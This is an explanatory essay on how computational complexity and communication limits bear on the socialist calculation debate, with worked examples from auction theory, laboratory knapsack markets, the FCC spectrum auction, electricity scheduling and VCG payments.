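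SH can't replace ETH everywhere, because it ignores logarithmic factors in the exponent. Suppose ten suppliers each offer ten designs for a part, and a manufacturer needs one design from each so that every pair fits together. There are 10¹⁰ combinations. For k suppliers with k designs each, ETH implied that no algorithm could do much better than the kᵏ steps needed to try them all. SH would allow an algorithm that takes about 2ᵏ steps, which is roughly 1,000 when k is 10. Szeider has proposed assuming the old limit for this problem. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) recovers many other limits from a weaker assumption, which is that no algorithm can find k mutual friends among n people in time that grows as the same power of n for every k.

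### Whether the hypothesis for PPAD survives

Rubinstein's own theorem is about finding any approximate equilibrium, even a bad one. He proved that, for some fixed error, finding one in a two-player game takes close to N^(log N) steps, assuming a conjecture called ETH for PPAD. Despite its name, this conjecture does not follow from ETH, and refuting ETH does not disprove it.

The conjecture concerns the example that introduced PPAD earlier, a walk through a building with exponentially many rooms. It states that finding the end of a walk takes 2^Ω̃(n) steps, where n is the size of the circuits that compute where each door leads. The tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than n by a factor of some power of log n. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the new algorithms reduce the exponent by no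 more than this, so they do not contradict the conjecture.

A formula about as long as the circuits can describe the condition for a room to be the end of a walk, so the new algorithms also speed up this search. The speedup refutes a version of the conjecture without the tilde, but not the conjecture itself.

Deng and colleagues use the surviving version to extend Rubinstein's result. In two-player games, the best polynomial-time algorithms guarantee that neither player could gain more than about 31% of the range of possible payoffs by switching strategies. They prove that for any percentage below 100, there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that limit on gains, even if the limit has to hold for only a small fixed share of the players.

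Another assumption, the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, has gained support. It was open when Deligkas and colleagues used it to study Fisher markets, and OpenAI has since announced a proof. If it is true, their limit on guaranteeing every buyer a nearly optimal bundle depends only on some PPAD problem being hard. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) uses the same conjecture to show that even an approximate equilibrium, within a small fixed error, is hard to find in some markets where people spend artificial money on chances of receiving indivisible goods.

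## Whether the harder task is computing or gathering information

Most of the hardness results so far assume a computer that already has all the data, including every buyer's value for every bundle and what every factory can make, and only has to do the calculation. Friedrich Hayek thought economists who started from this assumption had skipped the main difficulty, which is getting the facts to whoever makes the decision.

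### Hayek's argument

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepts that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if one mind had all the relevant facts. But nobody ever does. Much of the useful knowledge in an economy concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper earns a living by knowing which steamers would otherwise sail half empty, and a factory manager knows that a machine is standing idle.

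This knowledge is hard to send to a central office because it changes daily. Statistics don't capture it well because they combine goods that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make many decisions, but he also needs to know how his choices affect everyone else.

Prices give people a summary of changes elsewhere in the economy. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and people who use tin start to economize, although very few of them know why it has become scarce. Demand for substitutes then rises, and so do their prices. Hayek claimed only that these adjustments went in the right direction, not that they were perfect.

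This objection to planning would stand even if P equalled NP. A planner with a fast algorithm for every NP problem would still have to find out which machines were idle. Conversely, the friends auction is NP-hard even if everyone's values are public. Cockshott and Cottrell point out that in another book Hayek also relied on the computational argument that nobody could solve the planner's equations in practice.

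### Counting bits instead of steps

Communication complexity, a field Andrew Yao pioneered, makes Hayek's question precise. Theorists count the bits that parties with private values must exchange, as in the earlier limits on simple auctions. They assume the parties can do unlimited computation, so the results do not depend on P ≠ NP, and they apply to markets as much as to planners.

Nisan and Segal (2006) prove in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that any method that always finds the allocation with the highest welfare must also reveal prices that support it. At these prices, no buyer would prefer a different bundle, and the seller could not earn more from any other allocation. The prices may differ between buyers, and each bundle may need its own price.

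Suppose, for example, that Ann and Ben both want a painting and exchange messages to establish who values it more. If the messages show that her value is at least £60 and his is at most £50, then Ann values it more, and £55 is a clearing price. If they show only that her value is at least £50 and his is at most £60, Ben might still value it more. The messages settle the question only when some price separates the two ranges. Nisan and Segal extend this reasoning to every possible allocation, and it holds even if everyone is honest. In a survey of the subject, Segal presents the result as a formal version of Hayek's insight about prices.

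Hayek was also right that prices can be a short summary, at least in convex economies. Leonid Hurwicz, and later Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, showed that one price per good is enough there, and that no other method in a broad class needs fewer numbers. But Nisan and Segal prove that with m indivisible items and no restriction on buyers' values, the messages must contain at least 2ᵐ − 1 numbers, one for each bundle. For 30 items, that is about 1.07 billion numbers.

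The proof uses cases in which every allocation is equally good, as in this example with two items.

| Allocation | Value to buyer 1 | Value to buyer 2 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 gets A and B | £10 | £0 | £10 |
| Buyer 1 gets A, buyer 2 gets B | £2 | £8 | £10 |
| Buyer 1 gets B, buyer 2 gets A | £3 | £7 | £10 |
| Buyer 2 gets A and B | £0 | £10 | £10 |

If buyer 1 valued A at a penny more, the second allocation would be the only best one, and at a penny less it would no longer be best. A method that always finds the best allocation therefore has to obtain her exact value for A, and likewise her other values. Whatever buyer 1's values are, there is a buyer 2 who creates ties like these.

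Settling for an approximate answer may not help. With two bidders, selling everything as one lot to the higher bidder guarantees half of the best welfare, but guaranteeing more is hard. Suppose both bidders value any bundle with more than half of the items at £1 and any bundle with less than half at nothing. Each also values some of the bundles with exactly half of the items at £1. Welfare can reach £2 only if the items can be split in half so that each bidder gets a bundle they value. To find such a split, the bidders may have to compare enormous lists of the half-sized bundles they value.

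The table shows how many bits two bidders must exchange, in the worst case, to guarantee more than half of the maximum welfare.

| Items | Possible bundles | Minimum bits | Time at a billion bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 155 million | 0.16 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 138 billion | 2.3 minutes |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.7 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 3.2 trillion years |

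Nisan and Segal calculate that typing the bits needed to allocate 40 items efficiently would take 164 years. A computer could send those bits in minutes, but someone would first have to decide which of 138 billion bundles were worth having.

### Which task is harder in practice

Nisan and Segal think communication is a worse bottleneck than computation. When they wrote, solvers could find the best allocation of hundreds of items from a given list of bids, but simulated auctions that had to discover bidders' values could handle only about a dozen items.

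However, their limits apply to the worst case, as NP-hardness does. They prove that the average case is also hard for some probability distributions, but don't claim that those distributions are realistic. When each bidder wants only one bundle, as in the friends auction, computing the best allocation is harder than gathering the information. If items are gross substitutes, both tasks are easy.

Accepting a small loss of welfare can also greatly reduce the communication needed. Suppose two bidders are dividing a million identical items, and each values the whole lot at £1. Finding the exact best division can require a million numbers. Each bidder could instead report only the quantities at which their value passes each half-penny. That takes 200 numbers of 20 bits per bidder, or 8,000 bits in total, and guarantees at least 99% of the best welfare.

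### One round of reports or many

A planner who collects one report from each person and then issues a plan is at a disadvantage compared with a market, where people respond to one another repeatedly. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) measures this disadvantage. In the paper's simplest case, there are n people and n items. Each person wants any one item from a private list, and the aim is to satisfy as many people as possible.

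If everyone names one item they want, they may all name the same one, even if their lists contain enough other items for everybody. Longer reports improve the result only slowly. With a million people, a planner who uses one round of reports and no randomness can't guarantee half of the best result unless each person may send at least 62,000 bits. With random choices, the proven minimum falls to roughly the square root of the number of people, or about 1,000 bits each.

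Short messages are enough if people can send them over several rounds. The method speeds up the rising-price auction described earlier. In each round, everyone without an item names one at random from those that would gain them the most at current prices. Each named item goes to one of the people who named it, and its price rises slightly. The expected result comes within any chosen percentage of the best after a number of rounds proportional to log n. Going from a thousand people to a million doubles the number of rounds, and each message is then about 20 bits long. The gap is exponential because one-round reports have to grow as a power of n, while the total each person sends over many rounds grows only as a power of log n.

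Even a few rounds help. For a million people, ignoring constant factors, other methods in the paper guarantee on average about 1/1,000 of the best result after one round, 1/100 after two and 1/10 after five.

The paper finds a similar gap in auctions where two bundles are never worth more together than apart. With several rounds, a practical number of bits is enough to guarantee half of the best welfare. With one round, no method can guarantee much more than 1/m^(1/4) of the best welfare for m items unless it uses exponentially long messages. For 10,000 items, that fraction is a tenth. This limit is also a worst-case result. If bidders' values are independent and everyone knows how likely each value is, one round of bids can achieve half of the best welfare on average.

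These results count against a planner who relies on a single census, but not against planning in general. Dobzinski and colleagues note that an interactive planner, like the board in Oskar Lange's scheme, can imitate a market and exchange the same information.

### Whether the right prices are enough

People may not be able to learn everything they need to know from prices, even correct ones. Hsu, Morgenstern and colleagues (2015), in *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?*, give an example with n buyers and n goods. Each buyer values a different good at £1, and everyone also values one of these goods, G, at £1. One buyer therefore wants only G, while each of the others would be equally happy with G or one other good. The best allocation gives G to the buyer who wants only G and gives each of the others the other good they value. The lowest clearing prices are all zero.

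At those prices, every buyer except G's own is indifferent between two goods. If they choose at random, about half the buyers will try to take G. In a version that hides which good is G, no tie-breaking rule can prevent this unless buyers coordinate.

Charging 10p for G and nothing for the other goods would solve the problem, because everyone would then strictly prefer their own good. But whoever set that price would have to know which good was G. Hsu and colleagues object that relying on a coordinator who knows the whole market defeats the purpose of having a market.

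This over-demand is usually small. If each buyer wants one item and no exact coincidences link the buyers' values, then at the lowest clearing prices, the number of buyers who might choose a good exceeds its supply by at most one. One extra buyer matters when there is only one unit, but hardly matters when there are 1,000. Paes Leme and Wong later found the exact condition under which markets with gross substitutes have clearing prices that avoid over-demand altogether.

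### Cockshott and Cottrell's reply to Hayek

Cockshott and Cottrell object to Hayek's picture of a single mind directing the economy, because planning offices have always divided the work among many people and kept the facts in written records. Computers can now do much of the processing. They also argue that firms routinely centralize knowledge that Hayek thought was local. Airline booking systems, for example, show travel agents everywhere which flights have empty seats. Other local facts, such as which worker is fastest, can stay in the factory, where managers can use them to carry out a central plan.

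They also think Hayek expected too much of prices. A manufacturer who sees the price of tin rise needs to know whether the cause is a short strike or the exhaustion of the mines, because each calls for a different response. This is a good objection to Hayek's claim that the cause does not matter, although traders do look for causes as well as prices.

Cockshott and Cottrell compare a market with a central plan by counting messages. In their market, each firm asks its suppliers for prices, receives quotes, sends orders and receives delivery notes. In their plan, firms tell the centre once which inputs they need, and afterwards report only their stocks. With a million firms, 100 suppliers each and 32-bit numbers, their formula gives about 1.7 gigabytes a round for the market. The plan needs about the same in the first round and half as much in later ones. They also expect the plan to reach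 equilibrium in fewer rounds.

The saving in each round depends on the assumption that technology never changes. If firms had to report their input needs again every round, the plan would need about as many bits as the market. Hayek accepted that planning would be much easier if little changed. A modern network can also carry 1.7 gigabytes easily. The harder question is whether managers can put what they know into a message at all, even if they have no reason to lie.

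### Whether AI changes the answer

According to INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), the newspaper's commentator Martin Sandbu thinks recent AI makes a socialist economy possible. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) makes a more detailed argument about firms. They think AI can turn local know-how into data that headquarters can copy, and can help headquarters process more of it.

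In their model, a company has N local branches, and headquarters can process information about K of them. Coordination multiplies the productivity of a manager's effort by λ, and a manager working without headquarters keeps a share α of their uncoordinated productivity. Central ownership is then certain to create more value if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For 100 cafés with α = 0.5, λ must exceed 7.6 if headquarters can process 20 cafés, but only 1.5 if it can process all of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Walmart as part of their evidence. It linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and let central managers decide what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, and that unusual preferences are hard to predict.

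Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the effect could go the other way. Much of a franchise's know-how about marketing and supply chains is at headquarters, and AI could give it to the owner of a single restaurant. He also doubts that a model of one firm supports conclusions about command economies. Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, agrees that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning but contends that Hayek's argument still holds.

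A recent simulation that seems to favour planning leaves out most of Hayek's problem. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a planner with a market in simulated economies of 150 sectors. The planner averaged 0.10 on an index of losses, against 0.31 for the market. But Fernández Salguero points out that the planner received the full table of which industries need which inputs, while the market's firms did not use it. In one typical run, about 41% of sectors had no firm.

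AI could reduce the effort of communicating without removing Nisan and Segal's limits. An assistant that knew its owner's tastes could value all of the roughly one billion bundles that can be made from 30 items, but not all those that can be made from 100. It could do better if it could predict which values were likely, because the limits assume that a buyer might value the bundles in almost any way.

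Prediction is harder when people haven't yet decided what they want. Cockshott and Cottrell cite Christmas shoppers, who often can't say what they will buy until they see the goods and their prices. They use this example to argue that planners don't need a list of everyone's preferences in advance. It is also a reason to doubt that an AI planner could collect such a list.

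## How laboratory and working markets handle hard problems

An experimenter can give every trader the same complete information, which removes Hayek's problem of dispersed knowledge and leaves only the computational problem. Peter Bossaerts and several groups of co-authors have run markets like this, in which traders have to solve a knapsack problem to work out what their securities are worth.

### The knapsack problem

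The knapsack problem is to choose which items to pack in a bag with a weight limit so that their total value is as high as possible. Suppose the bag holds 2 kg and there are three items.

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 kg | £2.00 | £2.00 |
| B | 2 kg | £3.50 | £1.75 |
| C | 1 kg | £1.00 | £1.00 |

The greedy method packs items in order of value per kilogram and skips any that no longer fit. Here it packs A, has no room for B and adds C, for a total of £3. Packing B alone would give £3.50. Without A, the greedy method would start with B and do better, despite having fewer items to choose from.

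With 12 items there are 4,096 possible selections. The experimenters measure difficulty by Sahni-k, the number of items a person has to pack correctly before the greedy method can complete the best selection. In this example it is 1, because anyone who starts with B has finished. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, found that people working alone succeed less often as Sahni-k rises, and that they search in very different ways. In one set of ten-item problems, each of 20 participants looked at only 3.6% of the possible selections on average, but together they looked at 42%. A market that pooled their work could therefore have drawn on many more selections than a typical participant saw.

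### Trading on the solution

In *Asset Pricing under Computational Complexity* (2018), Bossaerts, Bowman and colleagues turned five knapsack problems into markets. Each problem had 10 to 12 items, and each item had its own security, which paid $1 if the item was in the best selection and nothing otherwise. The 78 participants, all University of Melbourne students, could see every item's weight and value. They began each round with $25 and 12 shares, traded for up to 15 minutes, and could try out selections on a screen that did not show whether they had found the best one.

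Participants found the best selection in 37% of attempts, ranging from 60% on the easiest problem to 6% on the hardest. At least one person always found it, but prices did not reveal the solution, as they would have if they had reflected the best knowledge in the room. One security traded between 25 and 95 cents and finished at 60 cents, but paid nothing.

To score the prices, Bossaerts and his colleagues treated each item's last price as the probability that it belonged in the bag. They drew items at random with those probabilities until the bag was full, repeated this 10,000 times, and calculated the average share of items that were correctly included or left out.

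| Sahni-k | Score of the prices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 52% |

Tossing a coin for each item would score 50% on average. Participants' submitted selections scored higher than the prices on all five problems, and significantly higher on three. The scores fell as Sahni-k rose, but had no clear relation to the number of ways to fill the bag.

The comparison between traders and prices somewhat understates how informative the prices were. If every correct item traded at 70 cents and every wrong one at 30 cents, anyone could find the solution by picking the expensive items, but random draws would often get it wrong. There was also only one problem at each level of difficulty, so some other feature of the problems could explain part of the decline. And participants couldn't sell shares they didn't own, which limited how far someone who knew a security was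 worthless could push down its price.

The result still differs sharply from those of earlier experiments by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder, who gave traders different pieces of information and found that prices could combine them well. Averaging works for scattered information because each new opinion brings the estimate a little closer to the truth, but traders can't average two poor solutions to a knapsack problem into a good one.

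Trading rewarded participants who solved a problem. They earned $8.21 from that problem on average, compared with $5.11 for the others. Some participants also learned from the market, since they were more likely to take a wrong item out of their bag when its security was cheap, especially if many shares were being traded.

The experiment shows that prices don't automatically reflect the best solution any trader has found. But the problems were small enough for a laptop to solve instantly, and the traders were students without solvers, so it can't show how well a market would do if its traders had good software.

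### Markets that help people find solutions

Bossaerts, Bowman and colleagues (2019), in *Computational Complexity and Asset Pricing*, found that markets worked much better with one carefully chosen security for each problem than with a security for every item. They based this design on the oracle in computer science, an imaginary device that answers one kind of question in a single step. Prices became far more accurate and knowledge spread more widely. The peer-reviewed version, *Resource allocation, computational complexity, and market design*, reports the same pattern from three experiments. According to the University of Melbourne's *Markets as oracles*, the designs made participants significantly more likely to find solutions, although the information that spread did not directly reveal them.

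This is surprising, because standard theory favours more securities. A price for each item can in principle show exactly what to pack, while a single price leaves many possibilities open. But somebody has to choose the security. The experimenters knew the solutions to their problems, whereas a regulator using this design for an unsolved problem would have to choose without knowing the solution.

In *Promoting Intellectual Discovery*, Meloso, Copic and Bossaerts compared a market with a patent-like prize. They argue that many inventions are knapsack problems, because the inventor has to find the right combination of parts. The Romans, for example, discovered that adding volcanic ash made concrete stronger. A patent would have rewarded only the first person to discover this, whereas in a market anyone who worked it out could have bought claims on volcanic ash and profited when its price rose.

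In the prize version of the experiment, the first person to solve a problem won $66. In the market version, participants traded securities like those in the later Melbourne experiment, and these securities paid out a total of about $66 per problem. Each group worked on four problems under each system. In the market, 27% of participants reported the correct solution, compared with 17% under the prize. Whenever anyone found the solution under the prize system, somebody also found it in the market.

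However, participants in the market had 14 minutes, compared with seven for those competing for the prize, because they had to trade as well as think. The experimenters also announced when someone had won the prize, so nobody else had a financial reason to continue. When Meloso and her colleagues doubled the time for the prize and delayed the announcement, the difference was no longer significant. The market therefore did at least as well as the prize in these experiments, but there is no good evidence that it did better under equal conditions.

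### When shopping is the hard problem

The earlier example of a shopper with £2.80 to spend on a trip, a laptop and a handbag came from research on markets in which many identical shoppers compete for such goods. There are two units of each good for every three shoppers, and nobody wants more than one unit of the same good. The market can clear only if a third of the shoppers buy each possible pair of goods.

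If all shoppers choose perfectly, they will split up this way only if the three pairs are equally good. With £3.20 each, this happens when the trip costs £0.10, the laptop £1.30 and the handbag £1.90. With £2.80 each, no prices clear the market.

*How Computational Complexity Can Restore General Equilibrium in Markets with Indivisible Goods* (Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the market could still settle if shoppers don't choose perfectly. At the prices in the earlier example, the laptop and handbag are the best pair, the trip and handbag are worth 40p less, and the trip and laptop 60p less. The shoppers who think hardest find the best pair, and the others choose one of the worse pairs. If shoppers happen to divide equally among the three pairs, everything sells. The researchers call this a complexity compensating equilibrium, because shoppers who think harder get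 more value.

An experiment tested the idea with 180 participants in ten sessions. In each three-minute round, a quarter of the participants were sellers, who had no use for the goods. In half the sessions, buyers had too little money for clearing prices to exist. Prices kept returning to a range where it is hard to tell whether a better choice is available, similar to the difficult range for random formulas described earlier. About 69% of buyers finished a round with a pair of goods, and roughly equal numbers held each pair. Buyers with the laptop and handbag earned between £1.02 and £1.31 more per round than those with the trip and laptop. Where clearing prices existed, the trip usually sold for five to ten times its clearing price.

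These results count against the standard theory, but they are weaker evidence for the new one. The equal numbers follow largely from arithmetic, because the goods were in equal supply and most sold in pairs. Most possible prices would put the shopper's problem in the difficult range anyway. The laptop and handbag together cost more than a buyer's whole budget about 57% of the time, so many buyers may have missed the best pair because they couldn't afford it, not because they failed to find it. Buyers also had only eight combinations to compare, since there were three goods.

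The experiment also gives a rare measure of how close a market came to the best allocation. Bossaerts and colleagues calculated in an earlier report that about 87% of the goods reached buyers who could use them. Weighting the published holdings by the goods' values gives about 88% of the highest possible welfare. This figure was 91% in the sessions without clearing prices and 86% in the sessions with them, so the market didn't need clearing prices to do fairly well. But although each buyer faced a hard problem, allocating the goods among them was easy. A planner who knew that the buyers were identical could have reached 100% by giving each of them two different goods in the right proportions.

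### A market for cold air

Computer scientists can also test markets in simulations, where they control what each participant knows. In *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control*, Ygge and Akkermans (1999) simulated a building with 100 offices cooled by air from a shared pipe. When there was plenty of cold air, a simple controller in each office kept the temperature within 0.06°C of its target. When cold air was scarce, offices near the start of the pipe took what they needed, and those near the end became too hot.

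Bernardo Huberman and Scott Clearwater proposed a market in which software agents traded cold air on behalf of offices. Ygge and Akkermans reproduced their result that the market reduced differences between offices at least tenfold compared with independent controllers. They then removed parts of the market to see which ones mattered. Taking away the agents' money or fixing the prices they bid made no difference. Removing the auction altogether improved the results about another tenfold.

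Part of the last improvement came from a flaw in the measure, which compared offices with one another and ignored whether the whole building was too warm. But the market succeeded mainly because its agents had access to the building's average temperature and average target, while the independent controllers had data only on their own offices.

| System | What each office used | Result when air was scarce |
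|---|---|---|
| Independent controllers | Its own temperature and target | Large differences between offices |
| Huberman and Clearwater's market | Its own data and building averages | At least ten times better |
| Controllers with shared data | Its own data and building averages | Much better than that market |
| Ygge and Akkermans's market | Its own data and a market price | As good as controllers with shared data |

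The last row supports Hayek, because a price replaced information about the other 99 offices. But the agents were programs that reported their true needs, and the best way to share out cold air is easy to compute. Ygge and Akkermans point out that a market offers no computational shortcut when the best allocation is hard to find.

### Buying back television channels

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) faced a much harder problem in 2016, when it set out to buy channels from television stations and sell the spectrum to mobile phone companies. Stations that stayed on air could move to new channels, but nearby stations can't use the same channel without interfering with each other. The FCC had to buy out enough stations for the rest to fit into fewer channels.

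Checking whether a set of stations fits in the available channels is NP-hard, and looking at stations in pairs is not enough. If five stations form a ring and each interferes with its two neighbours, any four can share two channels by alternating, but all five can't, because the first and last stations are neighbours and would get the same channel. The real problem involved nearly 3,000 stations in the United States and Canada and about 2.7 million restrictions on pairs of stations.

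The FCC bought the stations in an auction with falling prices:

1. The FCC offered each station a high price to go off air.
2. Before lowering a station's price, software checked whether the station could still fit in the remaining channels alongside all those that had already decided to stay on air.
3. If it could, the price fell, and the owner chose whether to accept the lower price or keep broadcasting.
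4. If it couldn't, or the software ran out of time, the price stopped falling and the FCC would buy the station at that price.

With this procedure, the FCC never had to solve the whole allocation problem. If a check ran out of time, the government might pay too much for a station, but the timeout could not leave a station without a channel.

Neil Newman, Alexandre Fréchette and Kevin Leyton-Brown helped build the software, called SATFC. Standard integer programming had proved unreliable at the national scale, so they translated each check into a satisfiability problem and ran eight solvers at once. The software also split problems into independent parts and reused solutions from similar checks. In simulations, it solved more than 95% of the checks within the short time available. The auction came close to the optimum in a restricted version small enough to solve exactly. Nobody knows how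 close the national auction came, because the full problem was too hard to solve that way.

The software could work out which stations would fit, but not what the owners would accept or what phone companies would pay. The FCC began with an ambitious target and had to reduce it three times.

| Stage | Spectrum to clear | Cost of buying out stations | Phone companies' bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
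| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.8 billion |

In the end, the FCC paid 175 stations to give up their channels. A planner with a perfect solver but no bids might have chosen the first target, which would have cost almost four times what the phone companies were willing to pay.

### Electricity markets

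Grid operators solve an NP-hard problem every day. In much of the United States, power plant owners tell the operator what it costs to start each plant and to produce each unit of electricity. The operator then uses integer programming to decide which plants will run the next day.

Suppose a town needs 150 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a certain hour and has three plants, each of which can produce up to 100 MWh.

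| Plant | Cost to start | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $20 |
| B | $1,000 | $40 |
| C | $0 | $70 |

Plant A should run at full capacity. The total cost is $5,000 if the other 50 MWh comes from plant B and $5,500 if it comes from plant C, so the operator should choose A and B.

To reach this answer, a solver first calculates the cost as if a plant could be partly switched on. Half of plant B would cost $500 to start and could produce the 50 MWh, for a total of $4,500. No real plan can cost less, so this is a lower limit. The solver then tries the plan with B fully on, which costs $5,000, and the plan with B off, which costs $5,500. With many plants, it can't try every combination, but it can rule out a large group of them when the group's lower limit is above the cost of a plan it has already found.

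When the solver stops, it has also proved how good the operator's plan is. If the best plan found so far costs $5,000 and the lower limit is $4,995, the plan is within 0.1% of the optimum. Engineers at MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, have described scheduling more than a thousand generating units this way, stopping at a gap of about 0.1% or after about 20 minutes. The operator needs a good plan only for tomorrow's grid, not for every possible grid.

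Better computing has saved money. When PJM, which operates the electricity grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, adopted integer programming in the mid-2000s, it estimated that the new method would save about $60 million a year.

Even with the best plan, the operator can't rely on a single price per MWh because, as with the workshop described earlier, no price makes 50 MWh the most profitable output for plant B. The operator can set the price at $40, the cost of one more MWh, and pay B an extra $1,000 to cover its loss. Paul Gribik, William Hogan and Susan Pope proposed choosing the price that makes such side payments as small as possible. Here that price is $50, and the side payment is $500, which equals the difference between the real optimum of $5,000 and the $4,500 it would cost if a plant could be half-started. By the earlier theorem about large markets, this difference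 does not grow with the number of plants, so in a large grid it should be a small share of the total cost.

Actual side payments are usually small. PJM's market monitor put them at about $90 million in 2020 and $180 million in 2021, roughly 0.3% of PJM's total billing in each year. Some of that money went to plants that ran for reliability, so the cost of indivisibility was lower. The payments can be much larger in extreme conditions, and they reached about $600 million in January 2014 alone, during severe cold.

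European day-ahead markets instead keep a uniform price in each zone and don't make side payments, so they sometimes reject a plant's offer to run for a block of hours even though it would have been profitable at the final price. These rules keep prices simple but reduce welfare somewhat.

A plan within 0.1% of the optimum can still be unfair to individual owners. Ramteen Sioshansi, Richard O'Neill and Shmuel Oren showed in 2008 that two plans with almost the same total cost can give a plant very different profits. The operator's choice between them may depend on when the solver happens to stop.

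### What bids and a central solver mean for the debate

The spectrum auction and electricity markets both use a central computer to process bids. Prices alone did not determine which stations stayed on air, and they do not determine which power plants start up. Both cases are evidence against the view that people who respond to prices will find a good allocation without help, at least when goods are indivisible and have to fit together.

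Grid operators' results are also evidence against the pessimistic version of the P versus NP objection. Their problems are NP-hard, but they regularly get within a fraction of a percent of the best plan for the bids they receive. In the laboratory, students trading without software produced prices that were little better than coin tosses on a problem with a dozen items, while solvers handle problems with thousands. The quality of the algorithm made far more difference than one would expect from worst-case theory.

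Supporters of planning can point out that the solver does what they have always wanted a planning computer to do. But the solver depends on owners who set their own prices and lose money if they get them wrong. It also covers only a small part of the economy: a grid operator schedules one product for a day or so, using plants that mostly exist already, whereas a national plan might have to cover 12 million products. These examples are also a biased sample, because governments are more likely to set up such a system where engineers expect a solver to work.

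A market can also rely more on planning in some hours than in others. When a plant in PJM faces too little competition, the operator can replace its owner's offer with one based on the plant's estimated costs. The operator then acts much more like a planner and has to know what the plant costs to run.

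## Whether honesty still pays when only approximate solutions are affordable

A grid operator's solver may find a plan within 0.1% of the optimum for the bids it receives. But if plant owners can earn more by misstating their costs, that plan will be nearly optimal for the wrong costs. Economists know a payment rule that makes honesty every bidder's best policy, but it requires the auctioneer to find the exact best allocation.

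### Charging bidders for the losses they cause

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed this rule between 1961 and 1973, and economists call it VCG after them. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, then charges each winner the loss their presence causes everyone else. With one item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

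Suppose two items, A and B, are for sale. Bidder 1 would pay £10 for both, bidder 2 would pay £8 for A, and bidder 3 would pay £8 for B. The best allocation gives A to bidder 2 and B to bidder 3, for a total welfare of £16. Without bidder 2, the auctioneer would give both items to bidder 1, and bidders 1 and 3 together would receive £10 of value. With her, they receive only bidder 3's £8. She therefore pays the £2 difference and gains £6, and so does bidder 3.

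A bidder's gain under VCG is her own value for what she wins, plus the others' reported value for what they win, minus the highest total reported value the others could have had without her. Her bid can't affect the last amount. The first two add up to the welfare of the allocation, measured by her true value and the others' reports. If she bids honestly, the auctioneer maximizes exactly this sum, so no lie can help her, whatever the others report.

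This protects only against people who lie alone. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 value their items at £4 each but agree to bid £11 each. They win both items and pay nothing, because if either were removed, the other's £11 bid would still win. Bidder 1, who was willing to pay £10 for both items, gets nothing.

### How approximation makes lying pay

Suppose the auctioneer can't find the best allocation and instead accepts bids from highest to lowest, skipping any that include an item already taken. With honest bids, bidder 1 gets both items, and welfare is £10 instead of £16.

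If the auctioneer keeps the VCG payments, bidder 2 can do better by bidding £11. She then gets A, bidder 1's bid no longer fits, and bidder 3 gets B. Without her, the auctioneer would have given both items to bidder 1, who values them at £10. Bidder 3 now gets £8 of value, so bidder 2 pays the £2 difference and gains £6. If she had bid honestly, she would have gained nothing, and bidder 1 would have paid £16 for items worth £10 to him, because the items would have been worth £16 to the other two bidders without him.

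Bidder 2's lie raises welfare to £16. VCG payments still tie each bidder's gain to welfare, so if everyone else is honest, a bidder gains from lying only when the lie leads the auctioneer to an allocation with higher welfare.

But bidders have to guess what the others will do. If bidder 3 valued B at only £1, bidder 2's bid of £11 would win her A at a price of £9. She would lose £1, and welfare would fall from £10 to £9. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) describes a sale in which a faulty algorithm gives one item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. The two people who want the item most each try to bid just below the other, and somebody who values it much less may win it.

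Nisan and Ronen prove that almost every approximation has this problem. They call an auction reasonable if a bidder who is the only one to want an item always gets it. A reasonable auction with VCG payments is truthful only if it finds the exact best allocation. If P ≠ NP, no fast auction with VCG payments can be both reasonable and truthful.

An auctioneer can keep VCG truthful by limiting the possible allocations in advance and finding the exact best one among them. For example, she could sell A and B only as a single lot. Bidder 1 would win and pay £8, and nobody could gain by lying. But this rules out the best allocation, worth £16, and B might go to a bidder who has no use for it while another bidder wants it.

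The formula for a bidder's gain also shows that, with VCG payments, lying can't earn a bidder more than the gap between the best possible welfare and the welfare the auctioneer's algorithm would have reached with an honest bid. In the example, the gap is £6, and bidder 2 gains all of it. If a solver always came within 0.1% of the optimum, no bidder acting alone could gain more than 0.1% of total welfare by lying. In a market worth £10 million a day, that is £10,000 a day, which could still matter a great deal to a small firm. Grid operators do not use VCG payments, so this limit does not apply to them directly.

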